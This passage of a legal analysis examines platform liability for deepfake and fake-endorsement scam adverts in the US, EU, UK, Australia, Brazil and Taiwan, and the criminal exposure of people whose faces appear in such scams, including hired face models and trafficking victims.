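In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property. A publisher of nude photographs had sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites with stolen pictures. The court feared that differing state laws would "fatally undermine" the immunity, since a website operator cannot easily know which state's rules apply to each picture. In *Suddeth*, Seeborg had to follow that decision. He also rejected the federal claim for false endorsement because it did not involve an established right such as a patent, copyright or trade mark.

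The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A dating advert on Facebook had used an old picture of Karen Hepp, a television news anchor in Philadelphia, apparently from a shop's security camera. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her publicity claim, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity* explains. The words "any law" fit this reading better than the Ninth Circuit's, although the concern about a patchwork is reasonable.

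So the choice of court matters. Meta is incorporated in Delaware, so a person shown in a fake can try to sue it there. If they have a Facebook account, Meta may invoke a clause in its terms that sends disputes to California, where *Perfect 10* applies.

A federal likeness right would remove much of the split between the circuits, because even the Ninth Circuit accepts that the exception covers federal intellectual property. The NO FAKES bill expressly places its new right within that exception. A platform in California would then have to defend how it handled notices instead of relying on immunity. But the bill covers only realistic digital replicas, so an advert with a genuine headshot and an invented quotation would probably remain subject to the split.

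### Huckabee and the question of knowledge

A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 must still prove the likeness claim. Between April and June 2024, three Facebook adverts falsely showed Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, endorsing products containing CBD, a cannabis compound. He sued Meta in Delaware under an Arkansas publicity statute.

The trial court relied on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), not *Hepp*, to reject Meta's Section 230 defence. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as the platform's own speech. Suddeth's argument about amplification might therefore have succeeded in Delaware.

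Huckabee still lost in November 2024. The Arkansas statute exempts service providers unless they know of the violation or are aware of facts that make it apparent, and the court found that he had not plausibly alleged either. According to Goldman's *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit's Repeal of Section 230*, he had apparently never sent Meta a takedown notice.

On 23 June 2026, the Third Circuit revived the claim. Phipps (2026), in *Mike Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, relied on three facts: Huckabee was a lifelong opponent of cannabis products, Facebook had carried similar fake adverts with other media figures, and one of the adverts linked to a counterfeit Fox News page. The first two would not have been enough without the third. The trial court must now decide whether Huckabee has adequately alleged that Meta used his likeness for its own commercial benefit. The decision is not binding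 precedent.

Huckabee will have to argue that point with his original complaint. He submitted a more detailed one, which described how Meta reviews adverts, only after the court had dismissed the case. The Third Circuit agreed that this was too late.

### The case for immunity

Section 230 lets a court end a weak case without asking what the platform knew. Goldman, in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, argues that inquiries into a platform's knowledge are unpredictable and dangerous for online publishers, and that almost any platform could face allegations like Huckabee's. He asks how Facebook could check that every linked page is genuine when one advert may send different viewers to different pages. If the law required such checks, self-service advertising might become unworkable, including for small businesses that depend on it.

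Tushnet raises a related problem with Bouck. If automated review of an advert gives a platform knowledge of the advert's contents, a platform that reviews nothing may be better off than one that tries to screen its adverts.

Perfect screening is an unreasonable standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of a million adverts contain a fake endorsement, and that a check catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine adverts. The check would delay 9,990 genuine adverts and still miss 50 fakes. If a platform had to pay for each of those 50, whether or not it knew they were fake, it would have a strong reason to reject any advert with a face in it.

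These arguments justify protecting a platform that has no specific reason to suspect an advert. They are much weaker once the person shown has sent a clear notice, or once the platform's own AI has written the false endorsement. For paid adverts, the Arkansas statute is roughly right to base liability on knowledge. Its test for when a violation is "apparent" is vague, but Congress or the states could narrow it by listing specific warning signs. Full immunity can protect even a platform that ignores a notice, which leaves the person shown with little legal leverage to get the advert removed.

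### What the complaint should allege

A complaint by a person shown should be specific about each of the following:

- **The advert.** It should attach a copy of each advert that shows the claimant, with dates and account details. Suddeth and Perkins greatly weakened their case when they gave up their claims about the adverts.
- **The platform's contribution.** It should name the tool and identify the words, picture or button that the tool created. Several differently worded versions of one advert may be a clue. The allegation should explain how the change strengthened the false endorsement.
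- **Knowledge.** It should give the date of every notice and state how long the advert stayed online afterwards. It should also describe anything that made the fake obvious, such as absurd returns or a link to a counterfeit news site.
- **The platform's use and benefit.** It should explain why the likeness made the advert more profitable for the platform, as Forrest did. An Illinois publicity claim in a suit against Meta and others failed in May 2026 because the claimant alleged no commercial purpose, according to Law360's *7th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Facebook Dating Defamation Suit Against Meta* (2026).
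- **The right and the court.** It should name the state statute and explain why that state's law applies. In the Third Circuit, it should cite *Hepp* as well as *Anderson*.
- **Any promise.** A contract claim should quote the exact sentence from the version of the terms that applied at the time.
- **The claimant's own loss.** It should claim the value of the likeness, lost clients and the cost of responding, and leave the viewers' investment losses to the viewers. This also reduces the risk from SLUSA.

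The adviser could allege most of this now, but she does not know whether the network's tools changed the advert. Her letter asking the network to preserve its records should therefore cover the advertiser's original upload, any text the network's AI generated and every version viewers saw. If she learns more after filing, she should amend the complaint before the judge rules on it.

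## Platform liability outside the United States

The adviser lives in Germany, where the social network cannot use Section 230 as a defence. The EU and several other jurisdictions now hold platforms financially liable for some fraudulent adverts. But the platform's payment often goes to the state, the defrauded viewer or the viewer's bank, and the person shown in the advert receives nothing.

| Rule | What makes the platform pay | Who receives the money | What the person shown can claim | Position in December 2026 |
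|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, as interpreted in *Russmedia* | Breaking its duties as a data controller | Anyone whom the breach harmed | Damages for proven harm | In force, but its reach is disputed |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Breaking the Act's own duties | The state or the EU; users who suffered a loss | Loss that the breach caused her as a user | In force |
| EU: Payment Services Regulation | Leaving reported fraud online | The bank that refunded the viewer | Nothing | Agreed, but not yet in application |
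| UK: Online Safety Act, advert duties | Inadequate systems against fraudulent adverts | The state | Nothing | Not in force |
| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Failing to take reasonable steps against scams | The state; scam victims | No clear claim | Passed in 2025; duties start sector by sector |
| Brazil: Supreme Court ruling | Carrying an illegal paid advert without proof of diligence | Anyone whom the advert harmed | Damages | In force |
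| Taiwan: anti-fraud act | Breaking its duties on adverts | The state; defrauded viewers | Probably nothing under this act | In force |

### The EU hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes it promptly after finding out. To avoid damages, a host that does not know about the content must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality obvious. Article 8 bans any general duty to monitor what users upload.

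A host that loses this exemption is liable only if another law makes it liable, and in Germany that law often provides only an injunction. In the 2026 case about fake profiles, OLG München held that the exemption did not protect Meta because it had removed the profiles too slowly. But the court treated Meta as an "indirect disturber", meaning someone who contributes to another person's wrong and neglects reasonable checks. A victim can get an injunction against an indirect disturber, but generally not damages.

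Renate Künast's case over the invented quotation shows the same gap. A Frankfurt court awarded her €10,000 against Meta in 2022. In January 2024 the appeal court upheld Meta's duty to look for copies but cancelled the payment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing on the injunction and damages for 27 October 2026 (Schebitz 2026, *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*). The Federal Court did not settle the case, which is now before the EU's Court of Justice (Brenneke 2026, *Löschung von Falschzitaten*).

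The Finanzfluss judgment, which Germany's federal bar (Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer) calls groundbreaking in *Meta haftet*, was also about stopping adverts. If Meta breaks the injunction, it pays the fine to the state, not to Finanzfluss.

A platform can also lose the exemption by being too actively involved in an advert. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace that helps sellers optimise or promote their offers may know too much about those offers to count as a neutral host. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that automated recommendations alone do not disqualify a platform. If the network's AI wrote part of the adviser's advert, her case would be closer to *L'Oréal v eBay*. She would need the same records of the advertising tools as a claimant in California.

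Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users of a service claim compensation for losses that the provider caused by breaking the Act. If the adviser has an account with the network and the network mishandled her notice, she could claim for clients who left because of the delay, but not for those who left before she sent the notice.

### The Russmedia judgment

On 1 August 2018, somebody placed an advert on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advert falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs of her. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

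A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000 for non-material harm, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025). A second court ruled for Russmedia because it considered the company only a host. The woman then appealed, and the Romanian appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the hosting exemption applied to a data-protection claim.

On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that it did not. It first had to decide whether Russmedia was a controller. It concluded that the company had helped to determine both why and how to publish the woman's data, for reasons that appear in Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026):

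- **Why.** Russmedia's terms let it use, change and pass on adverts at any time without a "valid reason". It therefore published the woman's data partly for its own commercial purposes.
- **How.** Russmedia decided how the site presented and classified adverts and how long they stayed online. It also let people advertise anonymously, which made it easier to publish someone's data without consent.

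It did not matter that Russmedia had no part in the advertiser's false and harmful purpose. The marketplace and the advertiser were joint controllers.

The advert also made a claim about the woman's sex life, which is sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Publishing such data normally requires the person's explicit consent. A marketplace that knows, or ought to know, that users may post adverts of this kind must therefore:

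1. identify adverts containing sensitive data before it publishes them;
2. verify whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear;
3. refuse the advert if the advertiser is someone else, unless that person gave explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies;
4. take appropriate security measures to stop other websites copying the advert.

Russmedia relied on the e-Commerce Directive, the older law that contained the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring. The Court held that the directive leaves data protection to the GDPR, so the hosting exemption cannot reduce a controller's GDPR duties. Russmedia could still rely on the exemption against other kinds of claim. The Court added that the required checks are not general monitoring.

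Removal within an hour is a good defence to an image-rights claim, but it does not excuse a platform's failure to make the checks that the GDPR required before publication. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a joint controller responsible for harm is liable for all of it, so the victim can sue the platform for the full amount and leave the platform to pursue the fraudster. The Court of Justice did not award the woman anything, because the claim is for the Romanian court to decide.

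### Does Russmedia cover a social network?

Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) says the judgment significantly weakens platforms' protection, but that it is unclear by how much because people already interpret the judgment very differently. A summary on LexBlog favours a narrow reading because the case combined a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a marketplace that the Court had classified as a controller.

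Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, sees grounds for a wider reading of the Court's ruling. Many services have similarly broad terms, allow anonymous posts, and earn advertising revenue from content whose promotion they control. The Court seems to list these features as alternatives, so one might be enough, and the ruling could then cover ordinary posts as well as adverts. But Woods also notes that the Court relied on the old directive's wording. The Digital Services Act now contains the exemption and the monitoring ban, in Articles 4 to 6 and 8 (Taylor Wessing, 2025), and it describes its relationship with the GDPR differently.

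Hamburg's data-protection authority, which handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram and YouTube within Germany, gave the most detailed answer so far in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (Der Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, May 2026). The authority considers that social networks can be controllers when their algorithms spread personal content for the networks' own commercial benefit. It also expects the new Act to produce the same result as the old directive, because their exemptions are nearly identical.

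The authority then separates what a network must do after a complaint from what it must do before publication:

| | Commercial accounts and organisations | Private accounts |
|---|---|---|
| After a complaint | Remove the content and take reasonable steps against recognisable copies | The same |
| Before publication | Take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use of sensitive data, which can include identifying the account holder | Normally no filter and no general identity check |

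It calls the duty after a complaint "notice and sweep" and argues that this duty should cover other serious violations as well as sensitive data, including some committed on a massive scale. It would not extend the check before publication in the same way, because software cannot easily judge whether an unfamiliar advert is equally serious.

Probably neither duty would fully cover the adviser's advert. The fraudster used a commercial account, so it would be reasonable for the platform to ask for identification. But *Russmedia* required checks before publication only for sensitive data, such as information about health, sex life or politics, and a false investment offer reveals none of that about the adviser. Her claim would be stronger from the day she reported the advert, particularly if copies kept appearing.

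Some other fakes would qualify as sensitive data from the start. Woods explains that a false statement about someone's sex life is still sensitive data. The same reasoning should apply to a fake in which a television presenter credits a pill with curing their own diabetes. It would be harder to apply to the fake of David Taylor-Robinson, in which he appeared to discuss other people's menopause symptoms.

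The wide reading is convincing when it treats a network as a controller of its paid adverts, because the network sells them, ranks them and chooses who sees them. It is less convincing for ordinary posts, because Facebook's terms, which the Hamburg authority quotes, give it a licence to use content only to provide its own products, while Russmedia reserved much wider rights.

German courts have not yet settled the matter. Seven weeks after *Russmedia*, the Munich appeal court decided the fake-profile case under image and name rights and still applied the hosting exemption. The Federal Court of Justice had paused Künast's case to wait for *Russmedia*, and its later referral suggests that *Russmedia* left some questions open. The ruling on that referral could help decide whether data protection law gives people like the adviser a reliable claim against a social network.

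### When a platform has to repay the bank

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is mainly about banks and other payment providers. A provider that lacks appropriate fraud-prevention measures will have to cover its customers' losses, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that a provider that has reimbursed a defrauded customer can recover money from a platform if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it.

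Suppose ten viewers each transfer €10,000 because of the fake of the adviser. Four pay before anyone reports the advert, and six pay afterwards while the network leaves it online. If the banks have to refund only three of those six, they can seek €30,000 from the network. The other seven viewers bear the other €70,000. The adviser receives nothing, although her report may have made the network liable.

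Refunds will depend partly on the type of scam. The agreement gives special protection to customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. To get a refund, a viewer who sends money to a fake investment group would normally have to show that the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate. If the bank owes no refund and makes none, it has nothing to recover from the platform.

The November 2025 agreement also requires advertisers of financial services to show very large platforms that they have permission to offer those services. This could help the adviser more than the repayment rule would, because a fraudster using a false name would struggle to prove that a regulator had authorised the investment group. The fraudster might still impersonate a licensed firm, so the platform would have to check that the account belongs to that firm.

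The rules came too late for her advert. MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 5 May 2026. In June, Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) expected the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication in the EU's Official Journal, which would be about March 2028 at the earliest. A bank or viewer planning a claim should check the Official Journal for the final text and date.

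### United Kingdom: duties that have not started

The UK's Online Safety Act treats posts and paid adverts separately. Platforms already have to protect users from fraudulent posts and remove such posts swiftly. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the measures on fraudulent advertising were "still being implemented" (Narayan (2026), in *Social Media*).

Those duties will apply to the largest social networks and search services. Under the legal framework described in *Annex 2*, from the regulator Ofcom, these services must prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, limit how long the adverts stay up, and remove them swiftly once aware of them. Ofcom first had to list the services covered, and a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia delayed that list, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

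Ofcom published its register on 30 June 2026 and draft codes on 10 July. The drafts contain nearly 40 measures, including verifying advertisers, testing platforms' own AI tools for misuse, and making boards responsible for fraud prevention, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom consults about draft code on fraudulent advertising* (2026). Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026), which closed on 2 October, covers only paid advertising, so a video on an ordinary TikTok account falls under the existing duties. The advertising duties were still not in force in early December.

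Ofcom will be able to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The money will go to the state, and the Act gives neither the viewer nor the person shown a right to compensation for a breach.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. If a viewer loses £10,000 through a fake Martin Lewis advert, each bank normally pays about £5,000, while the platform pays nothing and Lewis receives nothing. The scheme doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

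Press reports in 2024 said the government planned to make technology companies contribute, but the plan had not progressed by December 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025). British banks therefore have good reason to support a rule like the EU's.

A British person shown in a fake could try to rely on *Russmedia* in a claim under UK data-protection law. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it. Woods also points to an older Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, in which the court suggested that the hosting exemption could protect a platform even against a data-protection claim.

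### Australia: who made the misleading statement?

In March 2022 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Meta over cryptocurrency adverts showing prominent Australians. The ACCC alleges that Meta engaged in misleading conduct by publishing the adverts, and that it also aided and abetted the advertisers or was knowingly concerned in their conduct. One viewer lost more than A$650,000. The ACCC's chair at the time, Rod Sims, said the adverts also harmed the people shown, and that Meta had not done enough even after some of them complained (Fortune (2022)).

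The difficult question is whether Meta made the false statements or only carried them. In 2013 Australia's High Court ruled for Google in a similar case about misleading search adverts, because users would understand that the statements came from the advertisers. The ACCC needs to show that Meta did more than Google did. Meta's targeting and its knowledge of earlier complaints may help the ACCC show this, though a complaint about one advert does not prove that Meta knew about the next.

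The case has moved slowly. Meta objected that the allegations were too vague to answer, and a judge ordered the ACCC to revise them, according to Maddocks' *ACCC Unfriends Meta Over Celebrity Ads* (2025). On 5 September 2025, three and a half years after the case began, another judge dismissed an application by Meta, let the ACCC file its amended claim, and ordered Meta to pay the ACCC's costs (Federal Court of Australia, 2025). The court has apparently not given a trial judgment since.

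The ACCC is seeking declarations, penalties and injunctions, none of which would compensate the people shown in the adverts. But a ruling that Meta itself had misled viewers could help them indirectly, because Australian consumer law lets anyone who suffers loss from misleading conduct claim damages. Performers have long used that law against false endorsements.

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Businesses in the sectors it covers must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government planned to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, including social networks. A company that breaks the framework's main duties could face a penalty of more than A$50 million, and a defrauded customer can seek compensation through a complaints scheme or in court.

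Under this scheme, a viewer's loss could be divided between the bank that sent the money and the platform that carried the advert. The scheme focuses on consumers whom scammers try to deceive, so it is a poor fit for the person shown in the advert. Its duties apply to a sector only after the government designates that sector, so a claimant needs to check whether they applied when the advert ran.

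### Brazil: presumed liability for paid adverts

Brazil's rule is the most useful of these for the person depicted. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for users' content only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Supreme Court (STF) changed this rule by eight votes to three on 26 June 2025, according to its *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

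According to the law firm BMA, the ruling presumes a platform liable for illegal paid adverts and for content spread by bots or inauthentic accounts. Under the 2025 wording, the claimant does not have to notify the platform first. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable. The adviser would therefore not need the detailed allegations that she would need in California.

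The two appeals arose from personal attacks, not investment losses. One concerned a fake Facebook profile in a woman's name. In the other, a court had ordered a platform to delete an online community about a teacher and pay her compensation, and the platform objected because it had obeyed the removal order.

Since 2009, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has held that someone whose picture is published for commercial purposes without permission can receive compensation without proving a loss. A Brazilian doctor shown in a fake supplement advert could combine that rule with the presumption against the platform. Viewers who bought the supplement could sue separately for the money they paid.

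The Supreme Court settled the final wording on 17 June 2026. According to Itabira Online, platforms can be jointly liable for harm from illegal content, especially if they failed to prevent or remove it. A claimant should use this version because it may qualify the 2025 text.

### Taiwan: fines and joint liability

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024. That September, the Ministry of Digital Affairs designated four foreign advertising platforms under the act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. The platforms must disclose who placed and paid for each advert and remove fraudulent adverts within 24 hours of an official notice.

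The ministry fined Meta three times in 2025:

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | NT$1 million | Failing to disclose who was behind adverts |
| 30 June | NT$15 million, about US$500,000 | The same failure, in 23 cases |
| August | NT$2.5 million, about US$82,000 | Missing the 24-hour removal deadline |

The Taipei Times (2025) reported the first two fines in July. A later Taipei Times (2025) report covered the third, for which the city of Taipei had notified Meta of 1,763 violations between 18 June and 14 July. Of these, 77 were failures to remove false adverts. The third fine comes to about US$1,060 for each of those 77 failures, and a single investment scam can cost a viewer many times more.

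Joint liability could therefore have a greater effect. A platform that breaks specified duties can be liable with the advertiser for the losses of people the advert defrauded. A viewer who lost NT$1 million could then claim the full sum from the platform without finding the fraudster. The person shown in the advert would probably have to rely on Taiwan's ordinary law on reputation and privacy, having lost no money to the fraud.

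Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs set up a channel to help public figures get impersonation adverts removed, by reporting the adverts to platforms on their behalf. A local financial adviser might not qualify as a public figure, and so might not get this help.

### Objections about monitoring and cost

Platforms argue that duties like these force them to monitor everything. In the Munich case, Meta said the injunction created no general duty to watch for essentially identical profiles. Woods sees the same problem in *Russmedia*. A platform that must find every advert containing sensitive data apparently has to scan them all, a much more open-ended task than comparing uploads with known illegal images. The Court of Justice said this was not general monitoring but did not explain why.

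The duties in *Russmedia* will often require automated upload filters, according to Loschelder (2026). The Hamburg authority warns that filters could delay or block lawful posts, particularly in political debates, and that people may say less if they must first prove who they are. These are serious objections to imposing the duties on ordinary posts. Free-expression groups have similar worries in Brazil, where ARTIGO 19 (2025) lists the presumption of liability among the problems with the Supreme Court's ruling.

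The objection is weaker for paid adverts, which large networks already review. Woods suggests that extra checks might make a platform lose its neutral status and therefore the hosting exemption. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act largely addresses this concern, since a host does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes steps to comply with the law.

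Cost is a better argument for small companies. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether the checks are proportionate and feasible for smaller businesses and for platforms with many adverts. A regional marketplace may not be able to afford staff to verify consent. The GDPR partly allows for this, because cost and risk are among the factors that determine which safeguards are appropriate.

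Large platforms have more adverts to check but also much better tools. Meta removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026 without waiting for reports, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). That is about 380,000 a month in a country of 23 million people. Staff could not assess that many adverts individually, so Meta evidently has software that can find them in large numbers. The figure does not show how many scam adverts Meta missed or how many honest ones it blocked.

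A payment that starts only after a report would avoid most of these objections. A law could give the person shown a fixed sum, say €500, for each day that a paid advert stays online after a clear report. If the network took 19 days, as in the Munich case, the adviser would receive €9,500 without having to prove that she lost a client. The network would not have to search for the advert, because her report would include its address. If it doubted her report, it could pause the advert while it checked and would owe her nothing.

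## When a recorded person is accused of taking part

A viewer who sent €10,000 to the fake investment group saw the adviser's face, heard her voice and can look up her office address. Hers is the only name the viewer has, so the viewer may well accuse her in a complaint to the police. An actor whose licensed avatar sold the investment, or a performer whom fraudsters hired for video calls, could face the same accusation.

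### Copied without consent

The adviser only published a webinar about retirement. Fraud requires intent, as does helping someone else commit it, and she cannot have intended to help a scheme she had never heard of. Global Dating Insights' *Woman Sentenced After Conning Men Out Of £15k On Dating Sites* (2015) describes a low-tech case in which Jacqueline Whittle put a young American woman's picture on fake dating profiles. In 2015 Liverpool Crown Court sentenced Whittle, not the woman in the picture.

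The police may still suspect the person shown, because ordinary face and voice recognition tends to identify the person the fraudster copied. Live calls make the accusation more convincing. A woman called Maria believed she was on live video calls with the crown prince of Dubai, according to Al-Monitor's *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026), and researchers traced some of these scams to crime syndicates in Nigeria. Few detectives would suspect the prince, but a financial adviser who does sell investments is a much more plausible suspect.

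Several kinds of evidence can clear her, though each has gaps:

| Evidence | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The webinar, matched to the advert frame by frame | The fraudster reused old footage | Does not work for a face swap |
| The social network's account and payment records | Someone else placed the advert | The account may be stolen or in a false name |
| The voice-cloning company's logs | A customer uploaded her speech and typed the script | The company may have kept none |
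| Her location and phone records | She was not on a live call | Little use for a recorded advert |
| Her dated reports to the network and the police | She tried to stop the fraud | A guilty person could also send them |
| Her bank records | The deposits did not reach her known accounts | They cannot rule out a hidden account |

Matching a fake to its source footage may not require forensic software. Taiwanese fact-checkers investigated Chinese social media accounts of supposed Russian women who praised life in China. 馬's *中國社群製造俄羅斯複製人 假敘事販賣白人美女與中國情懷* describes how they matched one account, "Lynna", to footage of the Swedish influencer Lana Blakely. Other accounts used the face of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian influencer who had publicly exposed the copying.

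The adviser should report the fraud to the police before a viewer reports her. If the police treat her as a suspect, she can stay silent until her lawyer has read the file. She should also warn her clients at once. Failing to warn them would not make her a party to the fraud, but a client who then lost money might argue that she had breached their contract.

### Hired to appear on camera

In March 2026 WIRED reported that scam operations hire real people as "AI models" or "AI face models" for video calls. It found dozens of recruitment channels on Telegram, according to Aiello (2026) in *Another Dark Side of AI Deepfakes*. Many applicants are young women, and recruiters look in countries including Turkey, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Cambodia.

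Scam compounds employ chat operators, who build relationships with dozens of people at once by text. When one of those people asks for a video call, the bosses bring in a model whose face is swapped to match the invented person (Malwarebytes, *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal*, 2026). One advert asked for about 100 calls a day, or roughly one every seven minutes over a 12-hour shift.

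Some applicants ask for high pay. Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that investigates trafficking, found a post from a 24-year-old Uzbek woman calling herself Angel, who said she spoke four languages, had a year's experience and wanted $7,000 a month. Nobody has shown what the models are actually paid. Some employers take workers' passports and allow very little time off.

Other models seem to work outside the compounds. An advert in FrankonFraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* offers voice recordings and videos on a monthly subscription to fraudsters who work alone. ("Pig butchering" is a scam in which fraudsters build a relationship with the victim before taking the money.) A model who serves several fraudsters may never meet any of them, which makes it harder to prove that she joined any one scheme.

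Forensic tracing cannot yet reliably identify a stranger behind a swapped face. The police are therefore more likely to find a model through seized phones, wage records or an advert she posted looking for work, which may show her real face.

FrankonFraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a fraud researcher who recognised a woman advertising for work on a Telegram recruitment channel. She had appeared as "Remina" in an attempt to defraud his mother two months earlier, and was now asking for $5,000 to $6,000 a month. She most likely made the calls with her own face, but a fraudster could have copied it from an earlier video, so a prosecutor would need more evidence than the resemblance.

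WIRED flagged about two dozen of the recruitment channels to Telegram, which removed none of them, according to Aiello. Telegram told WIRED that it forbids scam content but must review such posts case by case because people can have legitimate reasons to offer their likeness. That is true of a post seeking an avatar actor, but it is a weak reason to keep a channel that recruits for romance scams.

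### What prosecutors have to prove

A performer who knows about the fraud can be liable even if she never touches the money. The main tests are:

| | Joining the scheme | Helping it | Laundering the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | She knew of the plan to defraud and intended to join it | She assisted the fraud, meant to help, and knew early enough to walk away | She knew the money came from crime and took part in a transaction meant to hide it or promote more crime |
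| England and Wales | She agreed to a fraud and intended it to happen | She knew the essential facts and intended to assist or encourage | She knew or suspected that an arrangement helped someone keep or control criminal money |
| Germany | She shared the plan and made a significant contribution | She knew that she might be helping a fraud and accepted this | She handled criminal money knowingly, or with gross carelessness about its origin |

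In England a performer may also commit the main offence herself. She commits fraud by false representation if she dishonestly makes a statement that she knows is or might be untrue, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The offence is complete when she makes the statement, even if the person on the call never pays.

A recorded person's job application may be the best evidence of what she knew. Some listings refer fairly openly to cryptocurrency schemes and romance scams. FrankonFraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes a post by a Ukrainian woman, Alona, who had spent four months teaching "clients" to invest through fake apps that showed their money growing. If she knew the apps were fake, she could hardly deny knowing about the fraud. A post that mentions only languages and video calls would prove much less. In US courts, prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness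 if the applicant believed there was probably a fraud and deliberately avoided finding out.

The Macau appeal judgment *第496/2024號 (刑事上訴案)* (2024) involved facts close to these, but no deepfake. The defendant met the victim, posed as a company executive, explained the investment and used a personal photo on the account profile. The court found that the defendant had understood the scheme and joined in from the start. It did not matter that others had carried out some of the later steps, because the victim would not have invested without the defendant's part. The court also linked that conduct to the victim's loss for the purpose of compensation, so a performer could owe a victim far more than she earned.

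Making video calls is not in itself money laundering, but some models also offer "identity verification". If that means passing a bank's face check for an account that fraudsters will use, the legal risk is much greater. In the Macau courts' *第397/2025號（刑事上訴案）* (2025), the defendant had opened ten accounts at three banks and sold them to strangers. The court inferred knowledge partly from years of public warnings against selling accounts. People who only move the proceeds can also be convicted under English law. Ahmed Ali Suleman was convicted over a money-laundering arrangement after he used his position in the textile trade to launder more than £1 million for romance fraudsters, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal who laundered money for romance scammers jailed* (2025).

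No reported conviction seems to identify the defendant as a hired model whose face was replaced by software. In the closest cases, prosecutors accuse people of running such frauds. In January 2026 South Korea brought home 73 suspects from Cambodia, including a couple in a deepfake romance-scam case (Connor, 2026, *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia*). The couple allegedly used deepfake personas to approach more than 100 people and allegedly took 12 billion won, or about $8.8 million (Asia Economy, *Ministry of Justice Requests Extradition of Couple*). Ghana has extradited an influencer, Frederick Kumi, to the United States over an alleged $8 million romance scam that used AI-made identities (서울신문, 2026, *뭐해?” “심심하다” 노인들 설레게 한 ‘문자’…120억 뜯었다*).

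South Korea also prosecutes ordinary staff. In April a court jailed 46 members of a phone-fraud ring for 20 months to ten years on charges that included joining a criminal organisation, according to Asia Economy's *46 Voice Phishing Ring Members Repatriated from Cambodia Sentenced to Prison*. The charge of joining would suit a case against a face model, because prosecutors could prove membership from wages and messages without matching a hidden face to each call.

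### Forced to perform

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, posed online as "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, after traffickers took him to a scam centre in Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that records he smuggled out show he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. By that number, he would look like a major offender.

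Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficking victims for offences that their traffickers forced them to commit. The legal protection varies a good deal:

- EU law requires member states to let their authorities decide not to prosecute or punish victims for such offences. It does not guarantee that they will.
- In England, section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives adults a defence if their exploitation compelled them to act and a reasonable person in their position would have had no realistic alternative. Once a defendant produces some evidence of this, the prosecution has to disprove it. The defence covers fraud.
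- In US federal courts, a defendant can plead duress, but the Supreme Court held in *Dixon* (2006) that the defendant normally has to prove it.
- The Southeast Asian convention on trafficking asks states only to consider not holding victims liable, in appropriate cases.

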